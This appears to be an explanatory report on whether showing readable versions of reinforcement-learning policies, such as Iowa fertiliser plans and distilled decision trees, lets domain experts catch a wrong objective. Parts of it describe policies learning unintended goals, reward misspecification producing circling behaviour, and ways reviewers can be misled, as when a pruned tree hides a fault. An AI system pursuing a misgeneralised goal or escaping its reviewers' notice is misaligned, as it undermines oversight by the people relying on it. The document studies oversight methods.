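# Does explaining a learned policy to domain experts expose a wrong objective?

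## Policies, rewards and what it means to catch a wrong objective

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to raise its total score. The score comes from a reward function, a formula that the developers choose before training. Training produces a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. People also write policies by hand, such as a hospital's treatment protocol. If the reward function leaves out something the users care about, training can produce a policy that scores well but serves them badly.

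One proposed safeguard is to show domain experts, such as agronomists or doctors, a readable version of the finished policy. They may notice that it optimizes for the wrong thing, or they may find the explanation plausible and trust the policy more than they should. Finding out which happens requires a clear definition of a wrong objective and a way to measure how often experts catch one.

### Nitrogen on an Iowa maize field

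Wang, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Developing and Integrating Trust Modeling into Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to decide when to apply nitrogen fertiliser to a maize field in Ames, Iowa, and how much to apply. Learning by trial and error takes thousands of growing seasons, so they used a crop simulator, Gym-DSSAT, with local soil data and the weather of 1999, a year without extremes. Each simulated day, the policy receives ten readings, including rainfall, temperature, soil moisture, growth stage and the fertiliser applied so far, and picks a dose between 0 and 200 kg per hectare.

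For every possible dose, a neural network estimates the total reward from that day until harvest. The program usually picks the dose with the highest estimate, but occasionally picks a random one to discover alternatives. It then moves its estimate for the chosen dose towards the reward it received plus the highest estimate for the following day. Once the estimates settle, the policy is to apply the dose with the highest estimate.

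Added up over a season, the reward is:

**Reward = 0.22 × Y − 1.5 × N − 15 × L − 3 × F**

Y is the yield, N the nitrogen applied and L the nitrate leached (washed out of the soil by water), all in kg per hectare. F is the number of fertiliser applications. The weights 0.22 and 1.5 are the prices of maize and nitrogen in dollars per kilogram. The 3 stands for the labour of one application. Wang and colleagues chose the 15, which is ten times the nitrogen price, to reflect environmental harm rather than a market price. The objective also includes a discount that the formula does not show. Training discounts future rewards by 1% a day, so income 150 days after a decision counts for only about 22% of its value.

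The researchers obtained four policies by setting the leaching weight, the labour weight or both to zero. They ran each through the 1999 season to get a fertiliser plan, and added an expert plan that comes with the simulator. Net income in the table is crop value minus fertiliser and labour costs, with no charge for leaching.

| Plan | Costs in the reward | Yield (bushels/acre) | Nitrogen (lb/acre) | Applications | Leaching (expert = 100%) | Net income ($/acre) |
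|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | none (not learned) | 147 | 200 | 1 | 100% | 684 |
| AI 1 | nitrogen, leaching | 147.46 | 160 | 8 | 35% | 693 |
| AI 2 | nitrogen | 146.15 | 147 | 6 | 62% | 700 |
| AI 3 | nitrogen, leaching, labour | 146.42 | 151 | 3 | 38% | 708 |
| AI 4 | nitrogen, labour | 147.39 | 156 | 4 | 54% | 707 |

The plans' yields barely differ. The plans differ most visibly in the number of trips across the field, with eight and six for the policies trained as if labour were free, and three and four for the others. Each plan covers only one season, and the same policy would produce different plans in different weather.

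### Objective error, model error and poor training

An expert who looks at plan AI 1 and says "nobody drives over a field eight times" has found an objective error, a difference between the policy's objective and what its users want. Here the reward lacks a cost. Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, produced a far larger error of the same kind when they deliberately made nitrogen free in a simulation of maize in Florida. The resulting policy applied 19,920 kg per hectare, while a policy trained with a nitrogen cost applied 200 kg and produced practically the same harvest.

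A wrong weight is harder to notice than a missing one. The $3 charge for labour looks reasonable unless the reader checks the units. Yield and nitrogen enter the formula per hectare, so the labour charge comes to about $1.20 an acre. But the net incomes in the table work out only if each application costs $3 an acre. As printed, the formula therefore charges less than half the labour cost used in the researchers' income figures.

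Even $3 an acre is low for anyone who hires the work out. Iowa State University's survey of farm rates, reported in No-Till Farmer's *Iowa's Average Custom No-Till Rate Increases by 65 Cents in 2025*, found an average of $7.30 an acre for spreading dry fertiliser and $13.05 for side-dressing, which places fertiliser beside the growing rows. At $13.05 a trip, AI 1 drops from $9 an acre above the expert plan to about $61 below it, and AI 4 also falls behind the expert plan. Hired rates include the machine, so a farmer with idle equipment would pay less. The right weight therefore depends on the farm, which a local expert may know better than a programmer.

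Prices also go out of date. According to the USDA Agricultural Marketing Service's *Iowa Production Cost Report (Bi-Weekly)* (2026), dealers' asking prices in May 2026 came to about $1.47 per kg of nitrogen as anhydrous ammonia and $2.05 as urea. The weight of 1.5 therefore suits anhydrous ammonia but is too low for urea. *Progressive Generalization Augmentation with Deeply Coupled RND-PPO and Domain-Prioritized Noise Injection* (2026) still uses $0.79, the figure in Tao and colleagues' formula from four years earlier.

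Model error is a different fault, in which the objective is correct but the belief about how the world works is false. In the Iowa simulation, the expert plan leaches 0.26 kg of nitrate per hectare. Jaynes, Colvin and colleagues measured losses of 29 to 48 kg of nitrogen per hectare from a drained field in central Iowa between 1996 and 1999 (*Nitrate Loss in Subsurface Drainage as Affected by Nitrogen Fertilizer Rate*, 2001). Long-running plots in north-central Iowa lost about 35 kg per hectare in an average year and about 1 kg in the year with the lowest loss, according to Iowa State University Extension's *Drainage Water Quality Impacts of Various In-field Nutrient Management Practices* (2015). These measurements come from other fields, and from drains rather than a simulated soil column, but the average-year loss is more than 100 times the simulated one.

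That gap leaves the leaching penalty with almost no effect. With a weight of 15, the penalty is $3.90 per hectare at 0.26 kg but would be $525 at 35 kg. An agronomist who objects that the policy is hardly penalized for pollution would be right, but could easily blame the weight instead of the simulator. Raising the weight would not correct the simulator's error.

Yields raise a similar problem, because the simulator is a fair guide to 1999 but a poor one to the present. In earlier work on the same site, *Learning-based agricultural management in partially observable environments subject to climate variability*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found the simulated harvest only about 6% below the average in 1999 variety trials. But on-farm trials in 2023–2025 averaged 228 to 242 bushels an acre, and the most profitable nitrogen rate averaged between 171 and 224 lb, according to Iowa State University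 Extension's *Residual soil nitrogen from crop year 2025*. An adviser who finds 150 lb too little may therefore disagree with the simulator's dated yields rather than with the objective.

The third fault is poor training, in which the program fails to find a good policy even though the objective and the simulator may both be sound. When Tao and colleagues restricted the program to readings that a farmer could obtain, every policy it learned by trial and error applied no fertiliser and no water, whatever settings they tried. With the same readings and reward, a policy that learned by copying a better-informed one earned about $1,408 per hectare, so neither the readings nor the reward caused the failure.

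The Iowa table may contain a milder case. With labour added back to net income, AI 4 earns $719 an acre and AI 1 earns $717, while the difference in their leaching is worth only about 30 cents. AI 4 therefore does slightly better than AI 1 on AI 1's own weights. Training may have stopped before reaching the best plan, or the daily discount, which gives later costs less weight, may have favoured AI 1, which applied seven of its eight doses after May. An expert who saw only the plans could not tell which explanation was correct.

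### A wrong reward and a wrongly learned goal

A program can learn the wrong objective even when the reward formula is right. It learns from the situations in its training, and a rule that earns the highest reward there may not do so in other situations. AI safety researchers call this goal misgeneralisation when the program still acts competently but towards a goal other than the one the reward was meant to encourage.

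The 2024 Iowa study contains a possible example. Wang and colleagues ran the policy trained on 1999 weather in a simulation with every day 5°C hotter, and it applied 250 kg of nitrogen per hectare. A policy retrained for the heat applied 60 kg, and its yield was within 1% of the original policy's. The reward had included a charge for nitrogen throughout, and the original policy had been economical in 1999 conditions, applying 180 kg. These totals don't show whether it had learned some goal other than profit or was just producing bad doses from unfamiliar readings.

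Reviewers can find a missing labour cost by reading the reward function, without seeing the policy. But if the reward function is correct and the policy has still learned the wrong goal, they can only discover this by examining the policy's behaviour or internal workings. This is the strongest reason to explain policies instead of just publishing their rewards.

### Two hypotheses about explanation

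An explanation gives experts a readable version of the policy, meaning any account of it made for people, such as a decision tree, a program, a highlighted image, a video or a text. Its fidelity is how often it takes the same action as the policy or correctly predicts that action. High fidelity does not protect against a wrong objective, because a faithful copy of a bad policy is also bad.

One hypothesis is that explaining a learned policy to domain experts exposes errors in its objective. Exposing an error means that an expert correctly says that the objective is wrong, and where, without also rejecting sound policies. This might work because experts know things the reward omits, such as the cost of a trip across the field, and can check a readable version of the policy against that knowledge.

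The rival hypothesis is that explanation mainly raises trust. A true explanation of AI 1's policy would be that small, frequent doses reduce leaching. This is coherent and even admirable, but it doesn't mention labour, because labour played no part in the policy's training. A reader who checks whether the explanation makes sense will find that it does, and so may trust the policy more.

Trust is a failure only when it is unwarranted. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) describes warranted trust as including the ability to judge when to rely on a system's outputs and when to reject them. Trust is unwarranted when confidence rises more than the ability to tell good policies from bad ones.

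Both hypotheses can be true at once. An agronomist might object to the eight applications, see the developers fix them, and then accept the leaching figures with less scrutiny than before. Evidence on human oversight in general is mixed. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) cites cases in which operators caught a system's errors and others in which they relied on it too much.

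Users' responses to advice are an imperfect guide to which hypothesis holds. Much of the evidence from farming concerns decision support systems (DSS), software that turns field data into a recommendation, such as whether to spray and how much. Seeing the recommendation and doing something else is called an override, and following wrong advice is called overreliance. But an override may come from habit as easily as from a sound objection, and a farmer may follow good advice without examining it.

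### Counting hits and false alarms

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose treating the search for errors as a problem in signal detection theory, which separates how well people can detect something from how ready they are to report it. Applied to policy review, it needs two rates. The hit rate is the share of faulty policies that reviewers flag. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound policies that they flag. The ability to tell the two kinds apart is:

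**d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)**

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. A d′ of zero means reviewers cannot distinguish faulty from sound policies, and each additional unit means the two groups are one more standard deviation apart. The criterion c measures how readily reviewers flag policies and equals minus half the sum of the same two z values. A lower c means reviewers flag on weaker evidence.

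The following figures are invented. Reviewers examine 100 policies, of which 10 are faulty and 90 sound.

| Invented case | Faulty flagged (of 10) | Sound flagged (of 90) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 5 | 9 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Explanation, reviewers grow suspicious | 7 | 27 | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| Explanation, reviewers grow trusting | 3 | 5 | 1.07 | 1.06 |

In the suspicious case, reviewers who see the explanation catch seven faults instead of five, but they also reject three times as many sound policies, and discrimination falls. They catch more faults because they flag more policies, not because they are better at telling faulty policies from sound ones. Had they kept their original d′ of 1.28 and flagged more freely, they could have caught the same seven faults with about 20 false alarms instead of 27. Someone who fears a missed fault far more than a false alarm might still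 welcome the change, though asking reviewers to be stricter would have been a better way to get it. In the trusting case, discrimination falls by nearly as much but reviewers flag fewer policies, which is the pattern of unwarranted trust. With only ten faulty policies, differences in d′ of this size could easily be chance, so a real experiment would need many more.

People can shift their criterion without getting better at the task. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, some of them with AI advice that was right 70% of the time. Those who received a recommendation with an explanation accepted a theme on weaker evidence than those who worked alone. Their c was lower by 0.34, compared with 0.19 for those who received a recommendation without an explanation. Neither d′ nor overall accuracy differed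 significantly between the groups, so a study that recorded only accuracy would have missed the shift. The task was very different from making decisions about fertiliser, and participants judged themes rather than an AI system's aims.

A test of surfacing also needs a stricter rule for what counts as a hit. A reviewer who rejects AI 1 because 160 lb of nitrogen seems too little has flagged a faulty policy for a reason unrelated to its fault, and should get no credit for finding the missing labour cost. Scoring reasons this way requires knowing the right answer beforehand. Experimenters can arrange that with a planted objective, a goal they deliberately train into a system before asking other people to find it. In the field nobody knows the right answer beforehand, and an expert's objection may itself be mistaken.

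## What a policy's behaviour can and cannot reveal about its objective

An agronomist who tries to work out a fertiliser plan's objective by reading it is inferring a reward from actions, a problem computer scientists call inverse reinforcement learning. They have shown that it often has no unique answer, even for an observer who knows exactly what the policy does in every situation. Seeing the policy under varied conditions narrows the possible objectives, and seeing the results of its actions can expose harm that the actions alone don't show.

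### Different rewards, same behaviour

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that developers can alter a reward in a particular way without changing the best policy. They assign any number they like, Φ(s), to each situation s. This number is called a potential. Whenever an action leads from situation s to a new situation s′, they add this term to the reward:

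**γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)**

The discount factor γ is the present value of one unit of reward received one step later. In an invented example, a field can be unfertilised, fertilised or harvested, with potentials of 10, 40 and 0 respectively, and γ is 0.9.

| Step | Original reward | Added term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertilise | −10 | 0.9 × 40 − 10 = 26 | 16 |
| Harvest the fertilised field | 100 | 0.9 × 0 − 40 = −40 | 60 |
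| Harvest without fertilising | 50 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 40 |

Under the original reward, fertilising and then harvesting earns −10 + 0.9 × 100 = 80, while harvesting at once earns 50. Under the new reward, the totals are 16 + 0.9 × 60 = 70 and 40. Both fall by 10, the potential of the starting situation, so fertilising is still better by 30. But the immediate reward for fertilising is −10 under the original reward and 16 under the new one, so an observer of the policy's choices could not tell whether fertilising is penalised or rewarded.

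Watching the training would not show whether the added term was used, either. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a program trained with the term makes the same updates as one that is trained without it but starts from different estimates.

Developers use such additions, known as reward shaping, to speed up learning, but other kinds of addition can lead to unintended behaviour. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes how Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles around the starting point. A potential term would have subtracted as much reward for riding away as it added for riding towards the goal. Ng and colleagues showed that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive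 number, adding a potential term is the only change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy in every environment.

Because shaping never changes the best behaviour, not knowing which shaped version a policy learned from does no harm. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) similarly distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity. Some rewards differ only in how they are written, like a price in dollars or cents. Others lead to the same behaviour in the observed environment but different behaviour elsewhere. In the second case, an error in the objective can go unnoticed because it does no damage in the season shown, even though it would do a great deal in another.

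Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards fit a given policy. A reward R fits policy π if, for every alternative action a:

**(Pπ − Pa)(I − γPπ)⁻¹R ≥ 0**

R lists the reward for being in each situation, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γPπ)⁻¹R gives the total discounted reward from each situation onwards if the policy keeps choosing the actions. Pπ and Pa contain the probabilities of each next situation under the policy's own action and under action a. The condition therefore means that taking action a for one step and then returning to the policy never increases the expected discounted reward. A reward of zero everywhere always meets the condition, because every policy then earns the same total. Ng and Russell had to add rules of thumb for choosing among the other rewards that meet it, such as preferring a reward under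 which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin.

A policy that sometimes takes second-best actions reveals more, because how often it takes each action indicates how much better one action is than another. But Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found that observing such a policy in one environment is not enough to determine the reward. With n situations and k actions, the reward consists of n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent facts, because the probabilities in each situation must add up to one, so n numbers remain free. With three situations and two actions, three of the six reward numbers could be anything.

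A policy's behaviour reveals least about its objective in situations the policy never reaches. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the reward in these situations is almost unrestricted, as long as it doesn't make reaching them better than avoiding them. A fertiliser plan for one mild season therefore reveals very little about what its objective would favour in a drought.

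### Wrong objective or poor training?

All these results assume that the policy is good at pursuing its objective, or at least that its mistakes follow a known pattern. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their paper is about inferring what people want, but the argument covers any agent that may pursue its objective badly. They split a policy into a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into actions. With no restriction on the planner, any reward can explain any policy. For example, a policy that fertilises may come from a good planner with a reward that favours fertilising, or from a planner that always does the worst it can on a reward that penalises fertilising.

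Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of a policy does not identify its objective, because reversing both the reward and the planner barely lengthens the description. Some of the simplest explanations are also absurd, such as a planner that ignores its reward and always produces the same policy. Observing more environments does not help, since a sufficiently odd planner can account for the behaviour in all of them. The observer needs an assumption about how the agent plans that behaviour alone cannot supply.

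Reviewers of the Iowa plans face a small version of this problem, because the eight applications in AI 1 could come from a reward that ignored labour or from a bad training run with a reward that included it. Developers are better placed than someone guessing at another person's motives, because they know the training method and can repeat the training.

### The five plans, scored on one another's objectives

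AI 2's objective was crop value minus nitrogen cost, which we can calculate from the Iowa table by adding the labour cost back to net income. The result is $717 an acre for AI 1, $718 for AI 2, $717 for AI 3 and $719 for AI 4, so AI 4 does a dollar better than AI 2 on AI 2's objective. On AI 4's objective, which also deducts labour, AI 3 earns $708 and AI 4 earns $707. Neither gap means much, because the table rounds incomes to the nearest dollar and a one-dollar difference could be anything from nearly zero to nearly two dollars.

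These sums use a labour charge per acre. The next table converts the yields and nitrogen amounts to kilograms per hectare, then applies the printed reward, which uses a labour charge per hectare. The table omits the daily discount. Bold marks the objective on which Wang and colleagues trained each plan.

| Plan | Nitrogen only | Nitrogen, leaching | Nitrogen, leaching, labour | Nitrogen, labour |
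|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 1 | 1,766 | **1,765** | 1,741 | 1,742 |
| AI 2 | **1,771** | 1,768 | 1,750 | 1,753 |
| AI 3 | 1,767 | 1,765 | **1,756** | 1,758 |
| AI 4 | 1,773 | 1,771 | 1,759 | **1,761** |

On these figures, AI 4 scores highest on all four objectives. On each of the other three objectives, it beats the plan trained for that objective by $2 to $6 a hectare. AI 3 no longer leads on AI 4's objective, so its earlier lead depended on charging labour by the acre. The remaining gaps are too large to come from rounding the yields, but chance differences between training runs could easily produce them, and the missing discount could change the ranking.

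Tao and colleagues found a larger reversal in their Florida simulation. The policy trained on a reward that penalised leaching scored 1,651 on that reward, while a policy trained only for profit scored 1,673. They note that, because of random starting values, the policies they tested may not be the best that training could produce.

An expert who sees only dates and amounts therefore cannot tell that leaching was missing from an objective. AI 3 applies 151 lb in three doses and AI 4 applies 156 lb in four, and nothing in those figures suggests that only AI 3's reward included a charge for leaching. For the four learned plans, that charge is between $1.40 and $2.40 a hectare, out of a total of about $1,770. Labour is easier to detect, from the number of trips.

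An expert who also sees outcomes is better placed to spot a wrong objective. The plans trained with a leaching charge leach 35% and 38% as much as the expert plan, and those trained without one leach 54% and 62% as much. Someone comparing AI 2 with AI 1 could rightly object that AI 2 leaches far more for almost the same crop value, and ask whether anyone had counted the damage.

Inferring the reward from leaching outcomes would still be a guess. If leaching had varied by chance, the two plans trained to limit it would have had the lowest leaching one time in six. But in Florida, the profit-only policy leached less (36 kg per hectare) than the one trained with a leaching penalty (39 kg), perhaps because charging for nitrogen and water already discourages waste. For experts, outcomes are more reliable evidence of whether a policy does harm than of whether its reward accounted for that harm.

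### How changed conditions narrow the possibilities

Suppose an observer of the invented field knows what each harvest is worth and that the policy is optimal, but not what fertiliser costs. Knowing the harvest values rules out the shaped reward. The policy fertilises, so 0.9 × 100 minus the cost must be more than 50, which puts the cost below 40. In a dry year the fertilised harvest is worth only 70 and the policy still fertilises, so the cost is below 13. In a worse year the fertilised harvest is worth 60 and the policy harvests without fertilising, so the cost is above 4. Observing the policy in these two extra situations narrows the cost from anything below 40 to between 4 and 13.

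Amin and Singh proved a general version of this. An experimenter who can place the agent in any environment can recover its reward as fully as is theoretically possible with a small number of experiments. If only certain environments are available, choosing the one that reveals most about the reward at each step is a good strategy.

Cao and colleagues showed that behaviour in two environments can be enough to identify the reward up to an added constant, which has no effect on behaviour, if the environments differ sufficiently and the same reward applies in both. Behaviour under two different discount rates in one environment can also be enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives exact conditions for two and three environments. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that a constant reward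 cannot explain all behaviour in some standard models of agents that choose partly at random, contrary to a well-known objection.

These results help less in practice than they seem to. Cao and colleagues assume that the policy chooses better actions more often, in a known way, and that the observer knows the exact probabilities. The Iowa policies always choose the dose with the highest estimate, so a reviewer can see where the policy switches doses but not how close the decision was. The theorems also assume that the reward depends only on the situation and the action. Skalse and colleagues showed that if a reward can also depend on what happens next, a reward inferred in a simulator may be almost completely undetermined wherever the real world works differently.

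Wang and colleagues' weather experiments nevertheless show that changing the conditions can reveal what a policy's objective favours. They trained a policy to balance the farm reward, without labour, against a formula for farmers' trust. The trust score falls as the nitrogen total moves away from 196 kg per hectare, the average that farmers in their survey reported using. In 1999 weather, this policy applied 190 kg in two doses, close to the 180 kg that AI 1 applied in eight. The researchers then made every day 5°C hotter and retrained the policies with and without the trust score. Yields fell by almost half. The policy trained without the trust score cut its nitrogen to 60 kg, while the one trained with it still applied 190 kg. An agronomist would ask why half the crop needs the same amount of fertiliser. The policy applies that much because its objective favours the customary amount.

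Retraining gave each policy a chance to adapt to the heat, so this was a test of the two objectives. Running an existing policy in unfamiliar weather, as in the 2024 Iowa study, instead checks whether it learned the wrong goal. Reviewers need to know which kind of test they are looking at.

### Experts do not have to recover the reward

Much of the theory is about whether an observer can identify the reward. A domain expert has the easier task of noticing that the policy does not serve what users want. One clear case, such as AI 1's eight trips across the field, is enough to show something is wrong, whatever the exact reward was. The expert checks whether the policy meets Ng and Russell's condition under the expert's own reward, instead of searching for every reward under which it would.

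If a policy fails an expert's review, then the objective, the training or the expert's own beliefs must be wrong. Passing shows only that the policy is acceptable in the situations the expert saw, since many bad objectives would produce acceptable behaviour there too.

Experts also bring the kind of assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs, such as that a fertiliser policy should earn money and that nobody enjoys driving over a field. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree that someone is being irrational, which suggests that people share such assumptions. But an expert's idea of a sensible plan may come from habit, and a policy that departs from it may be better.

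### Which situations and consequences to show

An explanation based on typical seasons is likely to miss errors in the objective, because different objectives often lead to similar actions in those seasons. Developers could instead list plausible mistakes, such as leaving labour costs or leaching out of the reward, and train a policy on each version of the reward. They could then search the simulator for conditions in which those policies act differently from the one under review, and show experts those cases. A wet spring would be a better test of a leaching charge than the mild weather of 1999. Experts should help write the list, because it would otherwise omit any costs the developers forgot.

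The explanation should also give consequences, including ones that the reward does not measure. If the reward omits a harm, the score omits it too, so showing the score cannot reveal it. The units also matter. Wang and colleagues reported leaching as a percentage of the expert plan's, which makes AI 1's 35% look like a large environmental gain. In absolute terms, the saving is about 0.17 kg per hectare, which is small enough to make an agronomist doubt the simulator.

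An explanation can also show the program's estimates for the actions it rejected. Skalse and colleagues compared sources of information about a reward and found that watching an optimal policy act leaves more rewards possible than almost any other source. Exact estimates of the total reward from each action leave far fewer. In the invented field, the original reward gives an estimate of 80 for fertilising and 100 for the harvest that follows, so the immediate reward for fertilising must be 80 − 0.9 × 100 = −10. For the shaped reward, the same calculation gives 70 − 0.9 × 60 = 16. The estimates therefore distinguish two rewards that no amount of watching the policy could tell apart. For a policy like the Iowa ones, however, the estimates come from a neural network and are only approximate. An error of a few dollars in a total of more than $1,700 would be enough to hide a $3 labour charge.

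## Ways of making a policy readable, and what each leaves out

A readable version of a policy can show what the policy will do next, which features of the situation lead to that action, or what outcome the policy's training favoured. An expert looking for a wrong objective most needs to see the outcome, but most methods show only actions or features. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers and separates policies built to be readable from explanations produced after training.

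| Form | Next action | Features behind it | Outcome sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree or program copied from a neural network | Usually | Those the copy uses, which may not be the network's | No |
| Policy trained as a tree or program | Yes | Yes | No |
| Saliency map (highlighted image) or feature scores | No | Which ones matter, but not how | No |
| Selected video clips | Only in the clips | No | Only results, in the clips |
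| Counterfactual ("what would change the action?") | In one altered situation | Those that would change the action | No |
| Forecast of future reward | Yes | No | Yes, as the reward measures it |
| Text written by a language model | If accurate | If accurate | If accurate |

### Copying a neural network into a tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the soil is wetter than some threshold. Each path through the tests ends in a leaf, which gives an action. Developers can copy a trained network into a tree, a process known as distillation:

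1. Run the network in the simulator and record each situation and the action chosen.
2. Fit a tree that predicts the action from the situation.
3. Run the tree in place of the network. Its mistakes lead to situations that the network never reached.
4. Look up what the network would have done in those situations, add the answers to the data and fit a new tree.
5. Repeat several times and keep the tree that earns the most reward.

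*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced the standard version, VIPER, which gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would lose more reward. VIPER uses the network's estimates to calculate that loss. If the reward omits leaching, a day when the wrong dose would pollute a river gets no extra weight for that risk.

The copy can also be a program. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Verma, Murali and colleagues trained a network to drive a simulated racing car, then searched for a short program whose actions were close to the network's.

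### A fertiliser tree that copies a human rule

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) presents INTERPRETER, a distillation system that turns the finished tree into a short Python program. In one test, which used Gym-DSSAT, the crop simulator behind the Iowa plans, the system copied a human rule instead of a network. The rule, from a maize experiment in Florida, is to apply 27 kg of nitrogen per hectare 40 days after planting, 35 kg on day 45 and 54 kg on day 80 (Gautron, Padrón and colleagues, *Learning Crop Management by Reinforcement*). It depends only on the date, and INTERPRETER's tree matched it with 100% accuracy.

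But no test in the tree uses the date by itself. The first test subtracts the number of days since planting from the kilograms of nitrogen applied so far, and if the result is above −17.5, the tree applies nothing. The table shows what the tree does over a season, with its tests nested in the only way that reproduces the human rule.

| Days since planting | Nitrogen so far (kg/ha) | Nitrogen minus days | Dose (kg/ha) |
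|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 0 | −39 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | −40 | 27 |
| 41 | 27 | −14 | 0 |
| 45 | 27 | −18 | 35 |
| 46 | 62 | 16 | 0 |
| 80 | 62 | −18 | 54 |

One threshold picks out both day 45 and day 80 because nitrogen minus the day number happens to equal −18 on both (27 − 45 and 62 − 80). The other tests determine which dose is due. Nitrogen minus grain weight separates an unfertilised field from a fertilised one, since there is no grain yet and the threshold of 13.5 lies halfway between 0 and 27. Nitrogen minus biomass separates the small crop of day 45 from the large one of day 80. Another test subtracts the growth stage, which is only a category code.

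INTERPRETER tests differences between pairs of readings because they work well in video games, where the player's position minus the ball's position is a distance, but kilograms minus days has no such meaning. The differences shorten the tree to five tests, whereas a plain calendar rule would need six thresholds to pick out three single days, but they also make the tree harder to read.

An agronomist could object to the units straight away, but it would be more useful to object that the human rule gives the same doses every season. Gautron, Padrón and colleagues (2022) note in *gym-DSSAT* that soil is often a crop's main source of nitrogen, that any surplus pollutes water, especially after heavy rain, and that a crop short of nitrogen early on needs fertiliser sooner. The human rule accounts for none of this. The tree does test biomass, grain weight and growth stage, so it appears to respond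 to the crop.

An expert from CGIAR, an international agricultural research organisation, validated the importance of each feature in the tree. Kohler and colleagues explain that growth stage is essential because maize needs the most nitrogen while its grain is filling. That may be true of maize, but the human rule doesn't use growth stage at all. One expert's opinion of one tree is little evidence of how often experts are misled, but it illustrates how an explanation can seem right for reasons that played no part in the policy.

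The tree also stops matching the human rule as soon as a farmer deviates from the schedule. If the farmer applies 30 kg instead of 27 kg on day 40, the human rule still calls for 35 kg on day 45, but the tree delays that dose until day 48, when nitrogen minus days reaches −18. The accuracy figure doesn't reflect this difference because the copied rule never applies 30 kg.

These problems concern how easy the policy is to read. The example can't show whether a tree would reveal a wrong objective in a learned policy, because the source was a human rule.

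### Size, fidelity and rare branches

Fidelity, the share of matching actions, can be high even when a tree copies a rule poorly. A tree that never fertilised would match the human rule on 157 days of a 160-day season, a fidelity of 98%.

Fidelity is also a poor guide to performance. Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, copied policies for two video games. One copy matched its original 82.9% of the time but played badly, while another matched only 54.7% of the time and played better than its original. Their trees also contain tests such as whether "Feature 12" is at most 14173.283. A neural network produced this feature from the screen image, and nobody has given it a meaning. *ReShap* (2026) also asked people to read a tree of numbered features. A reader can work out the next action from such a tree without learning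 why the policy chooses it.

Higher fidelity usually requires a bigger tree. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), trees limited to 15 consecutive tests had about 1,801 leaves each, and trees limited to 20 had about 4,201. Nobody could review that many leaves one by one. The paper calls the most frequently tested features an "interpretable audit trail", but the three it lists account for only 39% of the tests.

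Even a large decision tree can be a poor copy of a network. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, allowed trees up to 1,024 leaves. That was enough to balance a pole on a cart, where the tree scored 488 and the network 500. On a simulated two-legged walker, the tree scored 1,815 and the network 3,917. A tree also has a limited number of distinct actions. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a tree that keeps a pole swinging slightly around the upright position, while the original network holds it steady.

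Ringer and Tokic then shrank their trees by removing the branches that the policy visited least, keeping each cut only if the reward stayed high enough. For a simulated moon lander, the tree earned 90% of the network's reward with 1,024 leaves, 62% with 126 and 78% with 32. Scores varied so much between episodes that the rise from 62% to 78% could be chance. Other readable forms also involve a trade-off between readability and reward. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) distilled about 40,000 policies and found no form that was best for every task.

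Cutting rare branches from a tree is risky when the purpose is to find faults. Suppose a network applies a heavy dose just before a downpour, on one day in twenty seasons, because its reward doesn't penalize leaching. Removing the tree's branch for that case changes about one decision in 3,200 and barely affects the reward, so the smaller tree would pass a check on reward. If the developers use that tree in the field, they remove the fault by accident. If they use the network and show experts only the tree, the experts will approve a policy without the fault while farmers use one that has it.

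### Policies that are readable by construction

Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that, for high-stakes decisions, developers should use readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that always matched the model could replace it, and any other explanation is sometimes wrong about the model. If a policy is built to be readable, experts review the same rule that people will use.

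Training a tree directly is difficult because moving a threshold slightly often changes nothing and then suddenly changes an action, so ordinary training methods have no gradual improvement to follow. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) changed the learning problem so that each step either tests one reading or takes a real action, which makes any solution a tree. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) searched for the best tree of a given size and found that VIPER's trees fell short of it. One reason is that a small tree may use up its few leaves copying choices that don't affect the reward.

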